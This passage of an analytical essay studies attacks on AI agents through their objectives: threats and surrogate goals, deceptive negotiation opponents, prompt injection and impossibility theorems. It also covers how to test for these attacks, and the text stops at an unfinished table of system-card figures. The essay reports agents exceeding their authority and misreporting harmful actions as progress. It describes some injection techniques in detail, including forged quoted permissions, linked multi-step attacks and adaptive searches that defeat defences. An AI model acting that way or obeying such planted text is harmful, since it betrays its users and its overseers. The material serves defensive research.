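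If Alice does test it, the agent loses $1,000 if it gives in and $3,000 if it refuses. Refusing means keeping to a plan that the agent would now prefer to break, as in resolute choice. A developer could fix the policy in advance so that the agent cannot reconsider, but this would deter Alice only if she knew about it and believed it. She could also commit to carrying out every threat, and if both sides make such commitments, they get the worst outcome. Baumann adds that a policy that makes threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to punish whoever adopts it, though he thinks the policy may still be worthwhile.

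### Surrogate goals

Baumann's own proposal leaves the agent as likely to give in as before, but tries to make the threats harmless. The developer gives the agent an additional goal, called a surrogate goal, that nobody would otherwise care about. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Oesterheld and colleagues use burning money. Bob's agent treats Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as Alice spending $100 on the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead. With the figures above:

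| The agent's response | Alice | Score by the agent's objective | Bob, if she threatens advertisements | Bob, if she threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | +1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Refuses, and Alice carries out the threat | −100 | −3,000 | −3,000 | 0 |

The first two columns of figures are the same for both threats, so the agent should give in equally often and Alice has no reason to object. Only Bob's result changes. If the agent gives in 60% of the time, his expected loss falls from $1,800 to $600. He can still lose his place in the market, because a surrogate goal does not prevent successful extortion.

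Bob has deliberately created the kind of gap that adversarial Goodhart exploits, and here it protects him.

Surrogate goals are hard to implement well. Alice has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, but the agent then has a reason to hide it so that nobody uses it as leverage. Burning money has to be as cheap and easy for Alice as advertising, or she will prefer the original threat. She might also make both threats at once. Even if everything works, both threats are equally good for her, so she has no reason to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could hurt Bob if a threatener never notices the surrogate goal.

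Researchers tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Each scenario included an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials without a surrogate goal, even strong models often gave in to the pointless threats as much as to the ordinary ones, and the researchers had to add instructions against this. The pointless threats fail the different-objective test, so the models may have been responding to the form of a threat, much as they might obey an injected command.

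Simply describing the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Two other methods made models respond to threats of burning money much as they did to ordinary threats. One was further training on examples, and the other used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one, and answer the rewritten version. The prompts had fewer side effects, changing the models' choices by at most 1–5% in unrelated situations where money might burn, compared with about 9% for further training. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. The experiments also had no real threatener, so they don't show whether a threatener would switch to burning money.

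### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. The players don't have to agree on what would otherwise have happened.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show why this helps in the game of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each player 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 from daring and rejects the coin toss.

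In the improved version, the players first make binding commitments about what they will actually do and pay after each result. They then play a symbolic version of the game, in which an original payoff of *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. A crash now gives each player −2 instead of −9. A lone darer still gets 5, the player who swerves gets 3 instead of 1, and two swervers get 4 each instead of 3. The extra value comes mostly from a move called Concede, which gives the player who makes it nothing and the other player 8. Nobody would normally choose it, but the commitments let the players share the 8.

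The method assumes that players will play the new game as they would have played the old one. This is reasonable for ideal players, because the rescaling leaves the strategic structure unchanged, but it is less certain for language models. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model might give in less often if it knew that a surrogate threat could do its user no real harm, so their three-prompt method keeps the original threat out of the final prompt. If the agent in the table stopped giving in to threats of burning money, Alice would go back to making threats about advertisements.

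The players also have to agree on which improvement to use, since a game may have several that favour different players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made improvements more common but tended to make this choice harder.

### Bargaining agents under pressure

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested how much an opponent could extract from language-model agents in four economic games. In one, two agents had to divide 100 units, and each had private costs of 30. A deal therefore created 40 units of profit to share, and either agent could walk away with zero. An automated search repeatedly rewrote the opponent's instructions and kept the versions that made the most profit.

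The opponent made 20 to 22 units on average against each of six models before the search, and 39 to 65 afterwards. An opponent that makes 65 leaves its target with −25, which is worse than making no deal. All six models lost money on average. GPT-5.2 lost 13.1 units per game, and the totals imply that it made a deal in only 13 of 20 games but lost about 20 units in each deal.

Hard bargaining alone can't explain these losses. An honest opponent could insist on 39 of the 40 units, and a target that believed the ultimatum was final would gain by accepting the remaining unit. But a target that understood the rules would never accept a loss. Wang and colleagues say the opponents mostly used negotiating tactics such as urgency and plausible constraints, but all four published examples contain false claims. In one, the opponent misstated how the game calculated profit, which made a bad offer look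 generous. The results are therefore better evidence of deception than of exploitation without it.

The researchers then had each model summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its prompt. Against the same opponent, average profits rose to between 1.6 and 9.3 units. The models no longer lost money, but they still earned far less than the 20 units an even split would give them.

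### When the objective is at fault

An objective is defective if the principal could remove the weakness without giving up anything they want. Cyclic preferences are a clear case. Reversing any one of the professor's three preferences would stop the money pump, and she can't consistently act on all three anyway.

The right fix for Pascal's mugging depends on the agent's job. No outcome of booking a flight is worth more than a modest sum, so an agent that books flights and has unbounded utility has a badly designed objective. A ceiling on its utility would fix this with almost no downside. But if a principal thinks that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good, a ceiling would misrepresent what they want. The fault may then lie in how the agent assigns probabilities, or in relying on expected value when the probabilities are so small.

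Nothing is wrong with the objective of Bob's agent. Bob wants it to care about his business, and anyone who can damage something an agent cares about can threaten the agent. Only an objective that nobody else can affect would rule out threats altogether, and an agent with that objective would be useless to Bob.

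## Is robustness to these attacks a coherent aim?

Bob's agent has a sound objective and is still open to threats, so a developer can't always protect an agent by giving it a better objective. The developer might aim for objective-aware robustness instead, meaning resistance to objective-exploiting attacks without loss of ordinary competence. The phrase has no settled definition. At least four more exact versions seem reasonable:

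- a good worst-case score, meaning that the agent does well by its own objective even in the worst situation an attacker can create
- bounded harm, meaning that no attack of a stated kind costs the principal more than a stated amount, and the agent works about as well as before when nobody attacks it
- no task-alignment effect, meaning that attacks succeed no more often when the harmful act looks useful for the task
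- authorised action, meaning that the agent does only what its principal has authorised, whatever it reads or sees

### A good worst-case score

Robust reinforcement learning has a formal version of this aim. The designer chooses a set of environments that the agent might face, and training looks for the policy with the highest robust score:

robust score = the lowest value, over all environments in the set, of the expected sum *r*₀ + γ · *r*₁ + γ² · *r*₂ + …

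where *r*ₙ is the reward at step *n* and γ is the discount factor. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, analyses this as a game between the agent and an adversary who picks the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) has a related model, in which the adversary can change only what the agent observes and tries to minimise its total reward.

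The drone that Xie and colleagues lured with an umbrella in their FlyTrap attack is a hard case for this definition. The controller's only goal is to keep the tracker's box at its original size, and the box is back at that size when the drone comes to rest beside the attacker. The drone therefore has a perfect score when it is captured, so an adversary who wanted to lower the score would have no reason to use this attack.

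Capture itself does not lower the drone's score, even if its real objective is its true distance. The lured drone does badly by that measure, but a drone that correctly stays 8 m from a man whose net gun reaches 9 m still has a perfect score when he fires.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found the same weakness in simulated robots. Each robot had learned to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. A car, for instance, earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost if it crossed them or broke a speed limit. The attacker made small changes to the car's observations, chosen to raise its reward. The average reward rose from 561 to 625 while the safety cost rose from 0.16 to 184, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual.

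Ordinary robust training didn't reliably help. Liu and colleagues adapted a standard method that teaches a policy to react the same way to true and disturbed observations. This training cut the car's cost under this attack from 184 to 12. But for a four-legged robot on the same task, the cost was 123 with the training and 121 without it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that adding the missing harms to an objective can never fully repair it, because nobody can turn everything a developer wants into a formula, and a trained model never satisfies its formula exactly. This is convincing for a general assistant, but less so for a Go program, because its owners want it to win and the rules define winning. The worst-case score is therefore a sensible test for a Go program, and it rightly counts KataGo's lost rings of stones as failures.

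### Bounded harm

The alternative is to measure damage to the principal separately from the agent's score. Liu and colleagues formalize this as finding the policy that earns the most reward under attack while keeping its safety cost below a fixed limit for every attack in a given class.

Liu and colleagues trained cars against either the reward-raising attacker or one that raises the cost directly. The average cost under both attacks fell to 0.04 or less, and the car's ordinary reward, earned when nobody attacked, fell by about a tenth. A simulated drone that had to fly in circles did worse. It lost about half of its ordinary reward, and the most harmful attack still produced an average cost of 7 or 11, depending on which attacker the drone had trained against. Liu and colleagues use a lenient threshold for failure, counting a method as failed only if it loses more than 70% of the ordinary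 reward.

*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) sets two similar requirements for language models. A model shouldn't obey instructions planted in a document, but it also shouldn't suppress text that looks like an instruction when the task needs that text, as when a user wants a manual translated.

Suppose a thief copies a real shop's checkout page so exactly that the agent cannot tell them apart. An agent that shops as well as it did before will pay on the real page, so it will also pay on the copy. No agent can therefore meet the definition if the permitted harm is zero, but an agent with a spending limit can meet it if the permitted harm is $200 per order and its user rarely needs to spend more.

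### No task-alignment effect

An agent that types its user's card number into every page it visits has no task-alignment effect, because attacks on it succeed 100% of the time whether or not they fit the task. An agent that falls for 5% of attacks that fit its task and 1% of others does have the effect, but it is far safer.

A developer could also require a low overall attack success rate, but that requirement would then provide most of the protection. One should also expect a sensible agent to show some task-alignment effect. Suppose 1% of requests for a card number at a checkout are fraudulent, compared with 50% on a page of product reviews. An agent that uses this information will hand over the number more readily at a checkout, including at the few fraudulent ones. To remove the effect, it would have to ignore useful evidence or never make a mistake. The effect is useful for finding out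 how an attack works, but it is a poor target for training.

### Authorised action

An agent limited to what its principal has authorised doesn't always have to judge whether a page or an email is honest. If the user asked for a summary, the agent can decline to send a payment without deciding whether the invoice is real.

Stating the limits clearly seems to help. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave email assistants 100 threads in which a colleague asked for both an internal job that the user had delegated, such as creating a ticket, and a message to an outside contact, which the user hadn't approved. When the assistants were told only what the user had delegated, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell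 to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The assistants still did the internal job nearly every time.

Prior experience with the delegated work also helped. In 300 other scenarios, agents handled between one and ten legitimate requests before receiving one that exceeded their permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the excessive request 7.0% of the time, compared with 29.9% without those earlier requests. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Roughly the opposite happened when a website gave coding agents five pages of honest help before making a harmful request. The likely reason is that the earlier legitimate requests showed agents what their permission covered, whereas the website presented its harmful request as the next step of the same procedure.

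The copied checkout page, which Wu and colleagues would not count as AgentBait, is also a hard case here because the user has authorised a payment. If the user authorised the agent to "pay at the checkout", it stays within that authorisation even though the money goes to a thief. Authorising it only to "pay a genuine shop" means it must again judge which shops are genuine. Similarly, an agent with authority to settle disputes could pay an extortionist without exceeding its limits.

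### Objective robustness is a different problem

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, uses a similar name for something else: failures in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) later called these failures "goal misgeneralization".

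Their best-known example is an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. It had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

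This failure can occur without an attacker. The lured drone isn't an example of it, because the drone pursues the objective its designers gave it. An agent can pass a test of objective robustness without meeting any of the four definitions above.

The two problems can still combine. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Anyone who knew this could lure the agent with something yellow, exploiting an objective that it had learned but its developer had never intended.

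### The argument that the aim is incoherent

All four definitions run into the copied checkout page or something like it, which suggests a more general argument:

1. A competent agent must respond to evidence about what would serve its goal.
2. An attacker can sometimes produce evidence that the agent can't distinguish from the genuine kind.
3. A policy must treat indistinguishable inputs alike.

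It follows that no policy is both fully competent and immune.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove the central step. Take an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. In one case the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays, given everything it has observed, including its memory and the results of any checks. If its observations are the same in both cases, *p* is the same too, so

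chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the honest request = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that pays 30% of the time pays 30% of the fraudulent requests and refuses 70% of the honest ones.

The theorem applies only to pairs of cases that the agent can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that it doesn't show that such pairs exist in every deployment. It also doesn't prevent an agent from doing better on all the other cases. The argument rules out only perfection, so a less demanding aim can still be coherent.

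Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove another impossibility result, which doesn't require indistinguishable inputs. They show that a filter that rewrites prompts before a language model reads them can't make every prompt safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous. Continuous means that similar prompts get similar rewrites. As a simple case, suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how dangerous it is, and only prompts below 0.5 are safe. The filter leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is unsafe.

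A prompt exactly on the boundary may do little damage, so Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about how steeply danger rises there to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through. Their result doesn't apply if a developer uses a filter that rejects prompts outright or has a person review them. The argument about indistinguishable inputs still applies to rejection, because refusing an honest request is one of the two errors in that argument.

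### How well the premises hold up

The best objection to the first premise is that an agent needs only the evidence its task depends on, and a designer can sometimes ensure that none of it comes from strangers. If the user supplies the address for the billing events, the agent doesn't need to trust a guide. On tasks like this, an agent can be both fully competent and immune to planted text.

Many tasks don't allow an agent to ignore outside content. In the refund example, the email may be the only evidence of the approval, so an agent that ignores such emails will ignore real approvals too. Training a model to ignore outside text can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. They hid 4,300 injections in emails and asked both models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model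 sent an email it shouldn't have, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. In another test, where emails claimed the assistant had permission to reply, SecAlign sent unauthorised replies 88.2% of the time and Llama 54.0%. This is only one pair of models, but the first premise looks right for an assistant that handles other people's messages.

One objection to the second premise is that what an agent can distinguish depends on what it can check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write and revise emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. In 96.7% of 150 scenarios, at least one of the emails got the assistant to send a message, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to quote a fabricated earlier message in which the user gave permission. This fooled the assistant, but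 one with access to the user's sent mail could have searched for the original and found nothing.

Labels that record where each piece of text came from would help for the same reason. *SecPO* (2026) trains models on the assumption that trusted instructions and untrusted data arrive with such labels, and it doesn't cover missing labels or malicious users. Even when labels are present, a model may not obey them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that no mechanism can guarantee that it will if the mechanism works only inside a model that processes instructions and data in the same way, though imperfect protection is still worth having. Labels also show who wrote something, not whether it is true, so false text on a fake shop's checkout page can still be labeled accurately.

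The second premise therefore fails for some agents. A drone with a reliable range sensor can tell a shrunken picture from a distant person, until someone learns to fool the sensor. An agent on the open web encounters a much wider range of claims, and each check covers only some of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which seems likely for agents that deal with strangers.

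The third premise is true as stated. The objection is that an agent doesn't have to choose immediately between acting and refusing. It can first do something whose result will differ between the two cases.

Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to a repeated choice between two doors. One door always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and an adversary decides beforehand which is which. If the agent's policy can't depend on what happened earlier, its best worst-case strategy is to toss a coin every time, which is worth 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. If it tosses a coin once, sees the result, and then always chooses the door with the reward, it gets 4.29. An agent that knew from the start which door had the reward would get 4.74.

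The agent can reasonably experiment here because a wrong door loses it only one round and the adversary can't switch the doors afterwards. But a wrong bank transfer may be final, and a website that helps five times before it attacks has changed its behavior after the agent tested it. The agent then needs a way to learn which case it is in before it takes the harmful step.

### When to act on evidence that may be false

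The rule for trusting a source also shows how common attacks can be before an agent should refuse. Acting is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack, *q*, is below *b* / (*b* + *h*), where *b* is the gain from acting on a genuine input and *h* is the loss from acting on an attacker's. An agent that saves its user $1 of effort but could lose $1,000 to an attacker should therefore refuse if more than about 0.1% of inputs are attacks.

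An agent that cared only about its worst case would refuse whenever an attack was possible, however unlikely. A designer who wants a useful agent therefore has to estimate how common attacks are, or leave the least likely ones out of the set the agent guards against.

Now let *b* = 1, *h* = 1,000 and *q* = 1%. Without a check, acting has an expected value of

0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 1,000 = −9.01

Suppose a check costs 0.1, catches 99.9% of attacks and never stops an honest input. Then the expected value is

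0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 0.001 · 1,000 − 0.1 = 0.88

Without the check, a sensible agent would have refused and got zero, so the check is worth 0.88 to it, not the full difference of 9.89. The check makes it possible to do the job. It also makes the agent much less sensitive to how common attacks are, because acting stays worthwhile until attacks exceed 45% of inputs, rather than 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on how many attacks the check misses. If it caught only 90%, the expected value would be −0.11, and the agent would do better to refuse everything. False alarms matter much less at these stakes. If the check caught 99.9% of attacks but also stopped half of the honest inputs, the expected value would still be about 0.39.

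The 99.9% must also hold against an attacker who knows about the check and may, for example, have an accomplice answer the phone. Checking the facts does not help against a threat that the attacker intends to carry out.

When a good check exists, the agent observes different things in the honest case and the attack, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem does not apply to that pair. When none exists, the designer can still reduce the loss *h*. If *b* = 1 and *h* is at most 50, the agent can act as long as attacks make up less than about 2% of inputs.

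### What the designer has to specify

Three of the four definitions survive as aims, but for different agents:

| Aim | Agents it suits | What the designer must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Good worst-case score | Agents whose score covers everything the principal wants, such as game players | The reward, and the situations an attacker can create |
| Bounded harm | Robots and agents that spend money, where someone can measure the harm | What counts as harm and to whom, the limit, the kinds of attack, and how much ordinary performance the principal will give up |
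| Authorised action | Agents that use someone's accounts and tools | What the agent may do, who can extend its permission and how, and what it should do when the permission is unclear |

The kinds of attack are probably the hardest item to specify. Research on Goodhart's law gives limited help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), for example, notes that its formal analysis assumes no adversary. A designer can use data to build a set of possible environments that has a 95% chance of containing the real one. The agent then has at least a 95% chance of doing at least as well as its worst score across the set. That guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who does something outside the set.

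Even when the set is fully specified, the worst case may be hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such problem. The calculation becomes manageable if the adversary's choice in each state doesn't restrict its choices in the others.

For agents that handle money or accounts, bounded harm and authorised action work better together. A rule about authorised payments doesn't stop an agent from paying a convincing fake shop, but a spending limit caps the loss. A rule about who may receive files could stop the agent from sending a confidential file to a stranger, which a spending limit wouldn't do. Permissions can also go out of date. Dykstra recommends recording the assumptions behind each delegation, so that someone can withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold.

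How permission is granted needs as much care as what it allows. The forged quotations worked because the assistant accepted permission from inside an incoming email. If software outside the model ensures that only the user's own messages can extend what the assistant may do, a forged quotation can't widen the assistant's authority, however convincing it looks.

A general assistant is the hardest case because its user often says only "handle my inbox", which leaves unclear whether it may confirm a meeting, accept an invoice or promise a refund. Until someone decides what the assistant may do, two testers could see it send the same reply and disagree about whether an attack had succeeded.

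## Measuring whether attacks work through the objective

Even when testers agree on what an agent may do, they can't learn why attacks worked by counting the successful ones. *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao et al., 2025) describes two web agents that each had to buy a product and fell for an attacker's pop-up. The agent running on GPT-5 read the pop-up correctly but rationalized accepting the risk. The other ran on UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate screens, and seems to have clicked because the pop-up stood out. An attack success rate counts these failures as the same, even though GPT-5 might have ignored the pop-up on a different task and UI-TARS might have clicked it on any task.

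That diagnosis relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not be what caused the clicks. Changing how the harmful act relates to the task and counting the clicks again would give better evidence.

### A paired test

To measure the task-alignment effect, a tester keeps the agent, the page and the harmful act the same and changes only how useful the act looks for the task:

task-alignment effect = success rate when the act looks useful − success rate when it doesn't

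Suppose a user asks an agent to renew a parking permit, and the page has a button that gives a stranger access to the user's calendar. The text beside the button claims that the office needs this access to renew parking permits in one version of the page, and to renew library cards in the other. The tester should also run both versions for a user who wants to renew a library card. Each text then fits one user's task but not the other's, so the result can't come from one text being more persuasive. AgentBait's wording experiment had only half of this design, because its user always wanted course A.

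The tester also has to vary separately whether the user forbids the act. These are invented success rates for two agents:

| Version of the test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Access looks useful, user doesn't mention it | 30% | 40% |
| Access doesn't look useful, user doesn't mention it | 5% | 40% |
| Access looks useful, user forbids it | 10% | 15% |
| Access doesn't look useful, user forbids it | 2% | 15% |

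When the user doesn't mention access, the task-alignment effect is 25 points for A and zero for B. But B fails more often in every row, so the difference alone would wrongly make B look safer. An average failure rate alone would hide that A's weakness depends on the task. Testers therefore need to report both the difference and the failure rate for the most effective version of the attack, since an attacker will use that version. For A, that rate is 30%, not the 17.5% average of the first two rows.

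A tester who mixes up usefulness and permission, as AgentBait's main experiment did, would compare B's first row with its last and get 40% − 15% = 25 points. B would then appear to have the same task-alignment effect as A, although B's whole difference comes from the prohibition.

The test needs many runs. With 100 independent runs for each rate, the 95% intervals are 25 ± 10 points for A's effect and 0 ± 14 points for B's. Narrowing B's interval to ± 5 points would take about 740 runs of each version.

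### Attacks that shift the agent's goal

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments for attacks that unfold over many steps. One kind, called objective drifting, gradually changes what the agent is trying to do. For example, a user tells a shopping agent to prefer cheaper products, and the attacker plants text favouring a particular brand in search results and product descriptions. Each piece of text looks harmless by itself. One language model plans the attack, another writes the text and revises it as the agent responds, and a third judges whether the agent's objective has changed.

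This is a slow form of goal hijacking. It has no matching version in which the planted text is unrelated to the task, so we can't tell from its success rates whether aligning the text with the task makes the attack more effective.

Another part of AgentLAB comes closer to measuring whether attacks work through the objective. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of getting agents to do an extra, harmful task. The one-shot attack plants a message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The linked attack adds plausible steps between the user's task and the harmful act. For instance, if the agent is adding a calendar event and the attacker wants it to send an email, the attacker first gives it a reason to search the inbox.

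| Model | Objective drifting | Extra task, one-shot | Extra task, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |

The linked attack did better on every model except Claude, which resisted both attacks. But the linked attack also had several turns and could adapt to the agent's responses, so we can't credit all of the gain to its link with the task.

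Jiang and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request at every step. On GPT-5.1, it cut the success rate of objective drifting from 73.7% to 31.0%, but that of the linked attack only from 21.5% to 20.8%. On GPT-4o, the rate for drifting fell from 79.2% to 51.7% and the rate for the linked attack from 79.9% to 66.7%. These results fit the idea that drifting makes an agent lose track of its task, while the linked attack makes it believe the harmful step is part of the task, so a reminder of the task does little to stop it.

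### Diverting an agent to a similar goal

Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) tested in *FocusAgent* whether an attack works better when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. They gave agents 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit and hid instructions in a banner. The ordinary banner told the agent to visit an outside address. The similar-goal banner gave it a new task built from the same template as the user's, but with different details.

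With GPT-4.1, the ordinary banner worked 32.4% of the time and the similar-goal banner 66.4%. With Qwen3 235B, the rates were 100% and 97.4%, but the similar-goal banner could not have done better than the ordinary one, which already worked every time.

Similarity may not explain all of the large effect in the GPT-4.1 result, because the two banners also request different acts and success may be counted differently for each. Qwen3 finished only 9.6% of its own tasks when nobody attacked it, so it can hardly have completed 97.4% of the attacker's similar ones. Presumably an attack counted as successful once the agent took up the new goal.

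The results are less consistent when the prompt includes a warning about attacks. On GPT-4.1, the similar-goal banner still did better than the ordinary one (44.7% against 32.1%), but on Qwen3 it did much worse (56.1% against 96.9%). So the experiment doesn't show that similarity generally helps an attacker. It also tests similarity between two goals, whereas a task-aligned injection doesn't change the agent's goal.

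### Pop-ups on shopping sites

SecureWebArena covers a wider range of attacks. Ying and colleagues ran nine agents on 330 tasks across six simulated websites, using two kinds of attack from the user and four from the page. Pop-ups succeeded at least 76.7% of the time against every agent, and every time against Claude Sonnet 3.7. Misleading advertisements succeeded between 3.3% and 93.3% of the time, depending on the agent, and instructions planted in the page between 0% and 46.7%. Each agent faced only 30 tasks for each kind of page attack, so one task changes a rate by more than three percentage points.

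On the two shopping sites, pop-ups and advertisements succeeded nearly every time against almost all types of agent. Ying and colleagues suggest that an agent making a purchase too readily clicks anything that seems to advance it, which would be a task-alignment effect. But the site itself could also explain the result, because a shop differs from an encyclopedia in layout, text and the kind of pop-up that looks normal there, and the benchmark doesn't test the same pop-up on the same site with different tasks.

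### Agents too clumsy to be harmed

An attack may fail because the agent can't operate the web page. Kerboua and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", a phrase they take from an earlier benchmark.

SecureWebArena helps detect the problem by scoring each run on three things: whether the agent's initial reasoning goes along with the attack, whether the agent takes a dangerous action, and whether the attacker gets the intended result. Aguvis, another model trained to operate screens, initially went along with planted instructions in 53.3% of tasks, but the attacker never got the intended result. Ying and colleagues interpret drops like this as the agent correcting itself, and they did see agents stop at a dangerous step. But an agent that got lost halfway would produce the same figures.

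A tester can find out whether an agent is resisting an attack or just failing to carry it out by having the user legitimately ask for the same act. Suppose two agents each fall for 20% of attacks that involve filling in a form. If the first fills in the form 95% of the time when its user asks, it is resisting most of the attacks, but if the second manages only 25%, it may be attempting most of them. If so, making the second agent more capable would make it more dangerous, even if its judgement stayed the same.

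An agent that is bad at its own tasks can still fall for an attack that requires only a simple action. In Kerboua and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 failed at more than 90% of its own tasks but followed the ordinary banner every time, because it only had to open an address.

### Attacks that never change

Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

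The automated attacks all work in roughly the same way. A program proposes some attack texts, scores how close each one came to succeeding, keeps the best and uses them to write new ones. On one standard set of agent tasks, fixed attacks beat two defences based on prompting as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. People did better still. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who between them succeeded in every scenario on a selected subset, compared with 69% for the automated search. (This compares a crowd with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better.)

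Prompt Sandwiching, one of the defeated defences, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search got past it by presenting the harmful act as a requirement for completing that request. Nasr and colleagues point out that more emphasis on the user's task doesn't help against this kind of attack.

This creates two problems for a paired test. With weak, fixed attacks, both rates may be close to zero, so the test finds no effect where a stronger attack would reveal one. If the tester improves only the texts that make the act look useful, the effect will look too large, so both versions need the same amount of optimisation. But an unrestricted search will probably make the "unrelated" text look relevant too, because appearing relevant helps attacks succeed. The tester therefore has to forbid any claimed connection with the task in that version and check the texts the search selects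 by hand.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A company estimating its losses also needs to know the effort required, since a defence that takes days to break will still stop casual attackers.

### What counts as a success

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what happened. In Hossen's tests, GPT-5.5 told the user that a harmful approval was progress. Records outside the agent are much better evidence. In the tests of Earn-then-Exploit, an attack counted only if it changed something on the server, and SecureWebArena takes the final outcome from the website's records.

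Using another model as the judge is less reliable. In SecureWebArena, GPT-4o judged the agents' initial reasoning, agreeing with human experts on 85.5% of 200 samples and disagreeing on the other 29. An optimised attack can make this worse by finding text that leads the judge to record a success when the agent hasn't carried out the harmful act. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

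Testers also have to avoid treating every refusal as a good result. Kerboua and colleagues tried a guard, a separate model that stops the agent whenever it detects an attack. The guard reduced the success rate of every attack to 0%, but the agents also completed none of their tasks under attack. Its false alarms reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed without any attack from 51.8% to 46.5%.

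Their defence shows why both figures matter. It uses a smaller model to remove text that seems irrelevant before the agent reads the page. With GPT-4.1, this cut the success rate of ordinary banners to 0.9%, and the agent still finished 42.1% of its tasks. It also cut the success rate of pop-ups from 90.4% to 1.0%, but the agent finished only 2.0% of its tasks. The filter removed the close button along with the attack, so the pop-up stayed in the way.

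Separate averages for task completion and harm can also hide whether the two happen in the same runs. An agent that finishes its task in half its runs and does the harmful act in half might do harm only when it finishes the task, or only when it doesn't. A tester can avoid this by reporting four counts: task finished without harm, task finished with harm, task unfinished without harm, and task unfinished with harm.

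A success rate also counts severe and trivial harms equally. Suppose half of the attacks in a test ask for an email address, which costs the user $1, and half ask for a $5,000 transfer. Agent C gives up the address 30% of the time and makes the transfer 1% of the time. Agent D gives up the address 10% of the time and makes the transfer 2% of the time. D has the lower overall success rate (6% against 15.5%), but it loses about $50 per attack, compared with $25 for C. Similarly, in *SEA*, blunt commands usually made fraud more frequent but less costly.

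### The figures in system cards

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These are some of the figures for Anthropic's models in 2026:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
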